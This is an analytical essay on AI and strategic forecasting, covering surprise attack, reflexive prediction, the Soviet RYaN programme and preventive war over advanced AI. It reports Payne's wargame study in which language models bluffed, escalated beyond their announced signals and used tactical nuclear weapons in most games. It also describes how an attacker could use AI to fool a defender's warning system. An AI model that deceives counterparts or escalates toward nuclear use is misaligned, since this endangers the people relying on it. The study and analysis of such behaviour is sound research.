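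The best-known prediction of the 2026 war on Iran is weaker still. On 25 February, The Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots to name a day for a hypothetical American strike, and xAI's Grok chose 28 February, the correct date. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4–6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. Together the four had named seven of the next eleven days, so if an attack came in that period, one of them was more likely than not to be right.

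### How an attacker could use AI

An attacker can use the same kind of software to check how its preparations would look to the target. Suppose the target's system raises an alarm when it estimates a 10% chance of attack. The attacker builds a similar system and tests several versions of its plan. Moving field hospitals to the border in the first week produces an estimate of 14%, while moving them on the last night under cover of an exercise produces 6%, so the attacker waits until the last night. AI could also write false radio traffic and social media posts to make the exercise look real.

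SLDinfo's *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, a commentary on the OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues, argues that a side whose AI can plan far enough ahead could set traps the other side cannot avoid, and that the familiar signs of an approaching attack would no longer give reliable warning. These are predictions, and there is little public evidence so far that anyone has used AI to defeat a strategic warning system.

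Some of the new data would be easy to fake. An attacker could fill dating apps with invented soldiers, for example, which would make the apps' records less useful for locating real ones. Brenner's longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), also lists spoofing by hostile AI systems among the reasons for continued surprise. An attacker might also interfere directly with the defender's software. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considers this similar to existing cyber risks, but more serious once commanders depend on the software to see what is happening and decide what to do. An attacker would probably prefer to corrupt a warning system quietly, because a sudden blackout would alert the defender.

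The attacker's model still leaves out the target's secrets. In 2021, American intelligence had reportedly penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, and a plan designed to look harmless from space would not have fooled a source inside the government. An attacker who picks the plan that its model rates least likely to be detected, out of 1,000, also tends to pick one whose chance of detection the model has underestimated. The defender can use AI to search for deceptions that would fool its own system, and then watch for them.

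Deception is also easier if the defender relies on a single system. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose starting with separate models, whose results analysts would compare, and eventually building one integrated simulation. Betts saw a similar problem in centres that "fuse" intelligence from several agencies. According to a review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he warned that they reduce competition between analysts. Brenner thinks that agreement among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely, because nobody would be left to argue for the unexpected.

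### Large invasions and small raids

AI will probably make it harder to surprise a country with a large ground invasion. An army of 150,000 needs fuel, ammunition, field hospitals and weeks of movement, which are difficult to hide or explain all at once. Small forces, and those that are always ready, such as missiles and aircraft, give much less warning. If AI also shortens the time an attacker needs to plan, as military planners hope it will, the defender will have fewer days to notice an attack coming.

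INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, cites the scholar Ariel Levite's definition of strategic surprise as a sudden realisation that one has been acting on a mistaken view of the threat. By that definition, a country that expects an attack but does not know when it will come has avoided strategic surprise, though it may still suffer badly. In early December 1941, American leaders expected war with Japan within days, and Japan surprised them mainly by where and how it struck.

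How much better warning protects a country depends on the attacker's aim. In 2022, Russia achieved local surprise north of Kyiv but failed to take the city, partly because weeks of warning had given Ukraine and its supporters some time to prepare. Better warning should therefore discourage aggressors who need to conquer and hold territory. It will do much less to discourage those who want to kill a leader or destroy a bomber fleet, because they can succeed in the first hour.

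## What happens when rivals forecast each other

A better warning system also changes what both sides do. An attacker who knows that its target can see troops massing may choose another plan, and a target that expects an attack may strike first. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a rival is often a reflexive prediction, meaning one that changes the behaviour it predicts.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty in 1928 with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes flees London on the train to Dover, and Professor Moriarty, who wants to kill him, gives chase. Holmes can stay on to Dover and cross to the Continent, or get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and the reasoning never ends. Uneasy Money's *Correct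 Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts how Morgenstern used the example to argue that perfect foresight is self-contradictory. He later used it again in his work on game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann.

Their answer, published in 1944, was that both men should choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Holmes does best by getting off early 60% of the time. Moriarty then averages 40 points wherever he gets off, so even a perfect forecast of Holmes's odds gives him no advantage.

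### When a published forecast can still come true

Ten years later, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast can be right even though people react to it. Herbert Simon (1954) applied the argument to elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to her vote. If a pollster publishes 58%, she gets 59.6%. If the pollster allows for the reaction and publishes 60%, she gets 60%.

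Such a forecast must exist if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in behaviour. The forecaster also has to know how people will react, which is usually harder.

In a crisis, the reaction to a forecast may change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government calls up its reservists whenever a public forecast of attack reaches 20%. The attacker then usually gives up, and the chance of an attack falls to 2%. If the forecast is below 20%, the government does nothing and the chance is 60%. No published forecast can then match the chance of attack that results from it. A forecaster who prevents the attack by publishing 60% still gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

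Machine-learning researchers now call this problem performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely and changes the data the bank uses to train its next model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to its predictions.

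A stable forecast can still be harmful. Suppose the chance of war is 10% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds 0.6 times its value to that chance. A forecast of 10% raises the chance to 16%, an updated forecast of 16% raises it to 19.6%, and further updates settle at 25%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but the risk of war is two and a half times what it would be without one.

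### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described the most dangerous case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears being shot and will shoot first.

Suppose two states are in this position. Peace is worth 0 to each, striking first is worth −1, a war in which both strike is worth −3, and being struck while waiting is worth −5. If *q* is the chance the rival will strike, then on average waiting is worth −5*q* and striking is worth −3*q* − (1 − *q*), or −1 − 2*q*. Striking is therefore better when *q* is above 1/3.

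If a system forecasts a 40% chance of attack, waiting is worth −2 and striking −1.8, so a government that trusts the forecast strikes. A rival that foresees this will strike too, because being struck while waiting would leave it with −5 instead of −3. Both end up with −3, although both preferred peace. If the forecast is 20%, waiting is worth −1 and striking −1.4, so the government waits. If the rival can see this, it has less to fear and the danger falls further. Johnson's fictional Taiwan crisis follows the same logic, with each side's precautions raising the other's forecast of an attack.

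Each government also has to worry about errors in the other's system. Suppose each sees a 20% chance that the other is planning an attack, which is low enough for both to wait. Then each learns that the other's warning system has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm that would lead the other government to strike. The total chance of being attacked is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, just above one in three. Both may therefore strike even if neither system has raised an alarm.

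Governments would struggle to learn from such a mistake. If one strikes because a forecast gave a 40% chance of attack, nobody can find out whether the rival would have attacked. Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't solve this, because a forecast of certain war gets a perfect score if it provokes a war, as does a forecast of certain peace if it reassures both sides enough to keep the peace.

The danger comes more from frightened states than from aggressive ones. If striking first were worth +1 to a state instead of −1, that state would strike regardless of the forecast. A forecast that an attack is unlikely can reassure a state that fears one, but an aggressive state would take it only as a sign that its victim was off guard.

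### How states avoid being predictable

States can also try to make themselves harder to predict. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modelled two states that begin with no secrets from each other, privately choose how heavily to arm, and then bargain. They found that the states may create uncertainty on purpose, even though it can lead to war.

Suppose A knew that B always bought a large army and always reached a settlement. B could save money by secretly buying a smaller army, since it would never have to fight. A would realise this and demand more. B therefore has an incentive to vary the size of its army and keep it secret, and A will sometimes demand too much when B happens to be strong.

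Better forecasting might therefore lead rivals to hide more, leaving them about as uncertain as before. The effect would depend on what they were trying to hide. A state can choose at random where to send its missile launchers, as Fearon suggested, but it can't change the size of its army from week to week. Unpredictability also makes it harder to reassure a rival, because a state that wants to show it won't strike first needs the rival to predict its behaviour correctly.

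### Feeding a rival's forecasts

An actor can also defeat a rival's forecast by supplying the evidence it is based on. In the 1960s, the Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed the idea of reflexive control, which means giving an opponent reasons to make the decision you want. The opponent believes he has decided freely. The deceiver needs a good model of how the opponent thinks, including what the opponent believes about the deceiver.

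The Allies did something similar before the Normandy landings in 1944. They knew that German commanders expected the main invasion near Calais, so they invented an army in south-east England and had double agents report on it. Germany kept substantial forces near Calais for weeks after the landings.

An aggressor that could copy a rival's AI forecasting system would know which evidence to plant. In Schelling's situation, it might stage a troop withdrawal that lowered the rival's forecast from 45% to 25%, so that the rival waited while the aggressor prepared to attack. A third state that wanted the two to fight could plant evidence that raised the forecast. Either scheme could backfire if the copy was poor or the rival's analysts expected a trick. It is also hard to show that reflexive control has worked, because that requires knowing what the target would otherwise have decided.

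### The Soviet search for signs of a first strike

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system to forecast an American nuclear attack. In 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers to look for signs that the West was preparing one. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. East German secret police records described by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, show that the KGB received money for 300 new positions to run it.

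The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) groups signs of a planned attack under headings such as political and military activity and the work of intelligence services. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, there were 292 signs, and many concerned offices and buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. If each sign had only a 2% chance of appearing in a month when no attack was planned, about six would still appear in an average month.

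Moscow also influenced the evidence it received. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so officers reported signs they did not believe in. Their superiors could then treat these reports as confirmation of their own fears.

RYaN also used a computer model, which The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates to 1979. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes a declassified 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board. According to the report, Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model, which used more than 40,000 weighted elements and set American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. An intelligence source claimed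 that a score below 40 would lead to a preemptive attack within weeks, though he was unsure how much the score affected real decisions.

If that account is right, the model measured how weak the Soviet Union was, but its users wanted to know whether the United States was about to attack. An American economic boom could have lowered the Soviet score even if nobody in Washington was planning a war.

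The most dangerous moment may have come in November 1983, when NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. Raising it might have given Soviet analysts another sign of an attack.

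Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Fischer (1997) concludes in a study published by the CIA that Soviet fears were probably genuine and not just propaganda. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support Gordievsky's account of the intelligence effort and show that fears of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. But Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that the usual view of RYaN as central to the November crisis is probably wrong.

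These positions are partly compatible. Soviet leaders may have feared war without expecting Able Archer to start one, and they could have feared it even without RYaN. The surviving catalogue of indicators dates from a year after the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what RYaN could do in 1983. The Soviet archives that might settle the question remain closed.

### How well AI models predicted each other

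In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, described earlier, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash had to predict each other's moves over 21 games and 329 turns. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
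| Average error in predicting the rival's move, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Predictions within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Moves within 50 points of the model's public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Moves at least 50 points more aggressive than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Games in which the model reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |

The scale makes some predictions look better than they were. A border incursion scores 50 and all-out conventional war scores 100, so a model that predicted an incursion when its rival chose all-out war would still be within 50 points. Among the nuclear options, though, being wrong by a single step could mean an error of more than 100 points.

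The averages also don't show that some mistakes decided games. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat. That prediction was wrong, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war.

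Claude's deception depended on how far it escalated. When its moves were well below the nuclear level, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the next level up, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its rivals could see its recent signals and moves but did not adapt.

Payne's best-known example of deception is less clear. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign against Gemini, which had learned to expect restraint. But GPT-5.2's public announcement on that turn matched the move it privately chose. Gemini could not see the announcement before moving, so GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour misled it, and it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 had planned this deception.

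At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the nuclear threshold. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to a milder result, nuclear signalling by both sides.

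### What the games can and can't show

The rules of the game favoured escalation, because on each turn the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory from its rival. GPT-5.2's losses in the open-ended games, where it played cautiously, are therefore weak evidence that caution would fail in a real crisis.

In one scenario, the models were also told that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In Schelling's example, changing the value of being struck from −5 to −100 lowers the threshold for striking from 33% to about 1%. Given the scenario's warning, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude noticed that other material in its instructions rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and began by pulling back.

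The game also included accidents, which could make a nuclear-level move more aggressive but never less. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of them and points out that they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. But accidents don't explain the whole pattern, because the models often deliberately used tactical nuclear weapons.

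The pseudonymous critic skyresearch objects in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* that Payne didn't have people play the same games or test whether different wording would change the results. The evidence that GPT-5.2 shifts from caution to aggression under deadlines also comes from only 12 games against the other models, four open-ended and eight with deadlines. The games with deadlines used different scenarios too, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. The shift is still a reason to be cautious about training models to escalate less, since restraint in one setting may not carry over to another.

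In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda and wargaming expert Andrew Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about people. Like Johnson, they suspect that models escalate partly because of the texts they learn from. These include public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing the threats.

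A planner using such a model to predict a human rival might therefore expect too much aggression. In Schelling's example, overestimating the chance of attack could start a war, while underestimating it could leave a country exposed. Payne's models made both kinds of error when predicting each other. On average, Gemini overestimated its rivals' moves by 55 points and GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43.

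## Does a clear forecast of decline invite preventive war?

A state that could forecast its rival perfectly might still have a reason to attack, if the forecast showed the rival growing stronger. The political scientist Jack Levy calls this reasoning "better now than later". As Fearon pointed out in 1995, the declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack.

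More information doesn't remove this cause of war, which is the commitment problem described earlier. Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight because nothing will hold the rising state to its promises. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war work this way, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

### How likely the decline has to be

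Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 each period, such as a province's yearly income. Each state values the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so owning the prize for good is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would settle who owns it. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning and war costs it 1, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A.

To avoid war, B can give A at most the whole of this period's prize, which is worth 1. After that, B will give A only as much as A could expect to gain by fighting. If A's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.4 by the next period, that is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, less than the 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks. If A's chance stays at 0.7, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and B can offer enough to prevent a war.

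A permanent split could have prevented the war. If B would also lose 1 by fighting, it expects only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from war, so both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave 7 to A and 3 to B. But once A is weaker, B could abandon that split and keep everything except the 3 that A could get by fighting.

If the chance of decline is *q*, peace is worth at most 6.4 − 2.7*q*. This drops below 6 when *q* is above 0.4/2.7, or about 15%. A may therefore attack even when its power will probably not decline.

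A sharper forecast can make A more or less likely to attack. If A's own estimate of the chance of decline is 10%, it stays at peace without a forecast, but a perfect forecast leads it to attack whenever decline is coming. If its own estimate is 30%, it always attacks without a forecast, and a perfect one prevents most of those wars. The table gives the number of wars in 100 situations, including the number when A uses a system that is right 80% of the time whether or not decline is coming.

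| Chance of decline | No forecast | Forecast right 80% of the time | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 26 | 10 |
| 30% | 100 | 38 | 30 |

When the chance of decline is 10%, the imperfect system does more harm than the perfect one, because 18 of its 26 wars are fought over a decline that would not have happened.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.4 by only four percentage points a period, B could keep the peace by giving A 96% of the prize in the first period and smaller shares later. A correct forecast of slow decline could therefore reassure a government that feared a sudden one. B could also slow its own rise if it knew what A feared and could control its growth.

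Governments have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. *Peaceful Uncertainty* builds this into a model of war and finds that earlier models, which assumed that states know how power will shift, predict too much war. If that is right, vague forecasts may have helped keep the peace, and AI could make them clearer. The table is a reason for caution, though, because uncertainty prevents wars only among states that would otherwise think decline unlikely.

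Forecasts of intentions matter too, because a declining state has little to fear from a rising state that wants nothing from it. But a hostile rising state would pretend to be friendly until it was strong. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state can make this pretence less worthwhile by containing its rival in limited ways short of war. Friendly behaviour then becomes more believable, and preventive war makes sense only against a rival known to have incompatible goals.

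### When the rise is secret

Economic growth is hard to hide or stop, but governments also gain power by deciding to arm. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such decisions. If one state can see everything its rival does, peace prevails, because the rival knows the first state would attack before the new weapons were ready. Better surveillance should help in this case, since it removes the rival's reason to arm.

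If B can arm in secret, it may hope to finish its weapons before A finds out. Knowing this, A may attack without firm evidence. With the numbers above, B could safely arm if A never attacked on suspicion, but A would always attack if B always armed. In a stable outcome, B arms just often enough to keep A's suspicion at about 15%, and A attacks some of the time. B is then not arming in about 85% of the attacks that A makes without firm evidence.

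A watching state also has to decide how long it can wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state working on a nuclear weapon while another follows its progress through imperfect intelligence. The second state waits until the weapon seems imminent, then attacks if the loss of power would be worse than the war. Luck matters a great deal, because nobody can predict when the scientists will succeed or when a spy will find out.

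In this situation, a government can become more alarmed the longer it hears nothing. Suppose a weapons programme has a 30% chance each year of completing its early work, and then a 10% chance each year of producing a bomb. If a government watching the programme sees no bomb and learns nothing else, it should estimate a 28% chance that the early work is complete after one year, 60% after three and 77% after five. A government that would attack at 60% might therefore go to war after three years without any news. But if the final step had a 50% chance of success each year, the estimate would never rise above 43%, because a programme that had completed its early work would probably have produced a bomb already.

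A reliable report that a nuclear programme is still at an early stage would prevent a mistaken war. But Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains that the state watching it may then become complacent and give the programme time to succeed. Better intelligence can therefore lead to fewer preventive wars and more nuclear states.

Bas and Coe also examined 219 cases from earlier research. According to Chicago Policy Review, preventive attacks followed in about 6% of the cases in which a bomb was estimated to be less than four years away, compared with 1.9% when it was further off. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought a bomb was near. Alarming estimates seem to lead governments to consider an attack far more often than to launch one. Existing hostility may also explain part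 of the link, since governments already hostile to a country may be quicker to believe that it is close to a bomb.

### Germany, the Soviet Union, China and Iraq

Germany before 1914 is the classic case of a state that feared decline. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways towards the German border. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled a conversation with Moltke in the spring of 1914. Moltke told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that he did not know how Germany would cope after that. Moltke wanted a war while Germany could still win one. The German mobilisation plan made the decline look more sudden than it was, because the plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready to fight, and faster Russian trains would ruin it.

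Russia's industry and army were growing quickly, so the military forecast was reasonable. It was much less clear that a stronger Russia would attack Germany. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced German leaders in July 1914, when the chancellor still hoped that Austria-Hungary could win a local war without Russia joining.

The United States had an atomic monopoly after 1945 and knew it would lose it, but its analysts misjudged when. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Some American officers and officials wanted to attack before Soviet forces grew stronger, and in August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called in a speech for a war to compel peace. Truman's government disowned the speech. Its main strategy paper that year rejected preventive war,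 partly because American bombs might not have defeated the Soviet Union and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

The Kennedy administration considered stopping China's nuclear programme, and in 1963 its envoy Averell Harriman tried without success to interest Khrushchev in the problem. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike that September, and China tested its bomb in October. Officials expected the bomb, but the forecast that it would cause only a small decline supported restraint.

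American leaders went to war in Iraq to prevent a decline that was not coming. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

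Debs and Monteiro's account of attacks made without conclusive evidence fits Iraq fairly well, but not completely. UN inspectors were back in Iraq by late 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government concerned only with that programme had a good reason to wait. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) offers a different explanation for the war, arguing that arming can make peace more costly than war. If Coe is right, an accurate forecast about Iraq's nuclear programme might not have been enough to prevent the invasion.

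American leaders had a far clearer forecast of Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons than of Iraqi ones, yet they attacked only Iraq, where they expected to win with few losses. Similarly, if A's losses from war in the example above were more than 6 instead of 1, A would stay at peace even if its decline were certain.

Most attacks on nuclear programmes have been smaller than the invasion of Iraq. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes, many of them on officially peaceful programmes under international safeguards. Despite inspections, the attackers evidently doubted that those programmes would remain peaceful.

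### Preventive attack over advanced AI

AI itself may now give governments a reason to expect a sudden decline. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could quickly design a far more capable AI, called superintelligence. The first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out that anyone who wants the United States to race for this reason should expect the race to be dangerous, because if Chinese leaders also believe that the winner will dominate, they have a reason to attack before the United States wins.

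*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps with cyberattacks first and then strikes on data centres if those failed. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

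Sabotage would have much smaller downsides for A than war, but it would have to work very well. In the example, A attacks when the chance of decline is above 15%. If decline were otherwise certain, even sabotage with no downsides would have to succeed about 85% of the time to make war unnecessary, unless A could repeat the sabotage.

In the RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

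An AI system that forecast the probability of the rival reaching superintelligence within a year would not solve the last problem. A government could decide to attack if the probability reached 50%, for example, but nobody could test the forecast, just as nobody could test a forecast of a disarming strike. The rival also could not tell how close it was to provoking an attack.

States are willing to attack data centres in some circumstances. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, and neither country it hit has nuclear weapons. A strike on Chinese or American territory to stop a research project would be much more dangerous.

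*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concludes that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits the bargaining example, because a stronger state expects more from fighting now. In that example, a state whose chance of winning might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 attacks once the chance of that decline is above about 7%, while a state facing an equal drop from 0.4 to 0.1 waits until decline is at least 26% likely. A state in the stronger position may still decide not to fight, as the United States decided during its atomic monopoly.

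Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what it can do. Drawing on RAND's research, the newsletter Import AI raises the awkward question of whether to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become if leaders who believe it are more likely to consider an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A confident AI forecast that a rival was months ahead could lead a real government to act with the same haste.

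### Reasons for fear and doubt

There are good reasons to doubt that a forecast of decline will lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. They also doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but Rendall and colleagues warn that such leaders may also ignore the danger of losing control of it.

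On the other side, Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to avoid being at a rival's mercy. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also more easily lead to war if both sides believed those chips would determine who won the AI race.

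AI could differ from the atomic bomb in how much a state expects to lose by falling behind. Suppose war would do A damage worth 7, so that attacking is worth 0 to it. If the worst B could do later was take the whole prize, A would not attack, whatever it forecast. But suppose B's superintelligence would leave A with no chance of winning a war, and B would use it to impose a further loss of 5. Waiting would then be worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 to A if B succeeded and 1 if it failed. A would attack if it thought B's chance of success was above about 22%, even though war would be so damaging.

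Forecasts of a rival's progress may also be badly wrong, and commercial interests can influence them. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and say that the American technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race. China might still start racing if it saw the United States do so. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead.

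A leading state can reduce the incentive to attack it without giving up its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive AI advantage over them. The United States would not have to remove their fears completely. In the last example, even if A was sure that B would succeed, it would stay at peace as long as it thought the chance of B abusing its power was below about 22%. It would still be hard for A to be that confident, because it cannot be sure who will govern B in ten years.

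A state that fears decline can also make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the race. If A's chance of winning would fall only from 0.7 to 0.66 with such measures in place, even a certain forecast of decline would not make war worthwhile. A would not need to trust B's promises, but A's leaders would have to be confident that their defences would work against weapons nobody has yet built.

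## Firms and small groups with the same tools

Private companies are building the AI that could make states fear decline, and they can buy or develop the same forecasting tools as governments. In principle, a violent group can too, though neither companies nor violent groups are in the same position as a state.

| | Do threats of punishment restrain them? | What mainly limits them? | Who bears the cost of failure? |
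|---|---|---|---|
| States | Usually, because a rival can strike their territory and people | Rival forces, and often poor foresight | Both populations, often more than the leaders |
| Firms | Yes, but only up to what the firm is worth | Money, law and competitors | Owners first, then lenders, governments and the public |
| Violent groups | Weakly, if members accept death | Skill, money and secrecy, often more than foresight | Victims, and usually the group itself |

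A firm can lose only what it is worth, so an accurate forecast of possible disaster may not deter it. Suppose a firm worth 100 considers a project that would earn it another 100 if it went well, but do 10,000 of damage if it went badly. Because the firm can lose only 100, it gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. A state that had to bear all the damage would want the chance to be below about 1%. If both accurately forecast a 10% chance of disaster, the firm could go ahead with the project and the state could reject it.

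### A precise number for losses

Banks and investment funds have long quantified risk. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. At that level, a bank with a daily VaR of $50 million should lose more than that on two or three days a year. In UCI News' *Forecasting risky business*, the finance professor Philippe Jorion praises VaR for combining borrowing, diversification and the chance of bad price movements in one dollar figure. But VaR doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the worst days.

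A lower estimate of volatility lets a fund take a larger position under the same risk limit. Suppose a fund with $100 million of capital accepts a daily VaR of $10 million. If the standard deviation of daily price movements is 1%, a normal distribution implies that prices will fall by more than about 2.3% on one day in 100, so the fund can borrow enough to hold about $430 million of assets. After a quiet year, its estimate of the standard deviation falls to 0.5%, and it can hold about $860 million. Its VaR is still $10 million, but a 12% fall in prices would now wipe out its capital, compared with 23% before.

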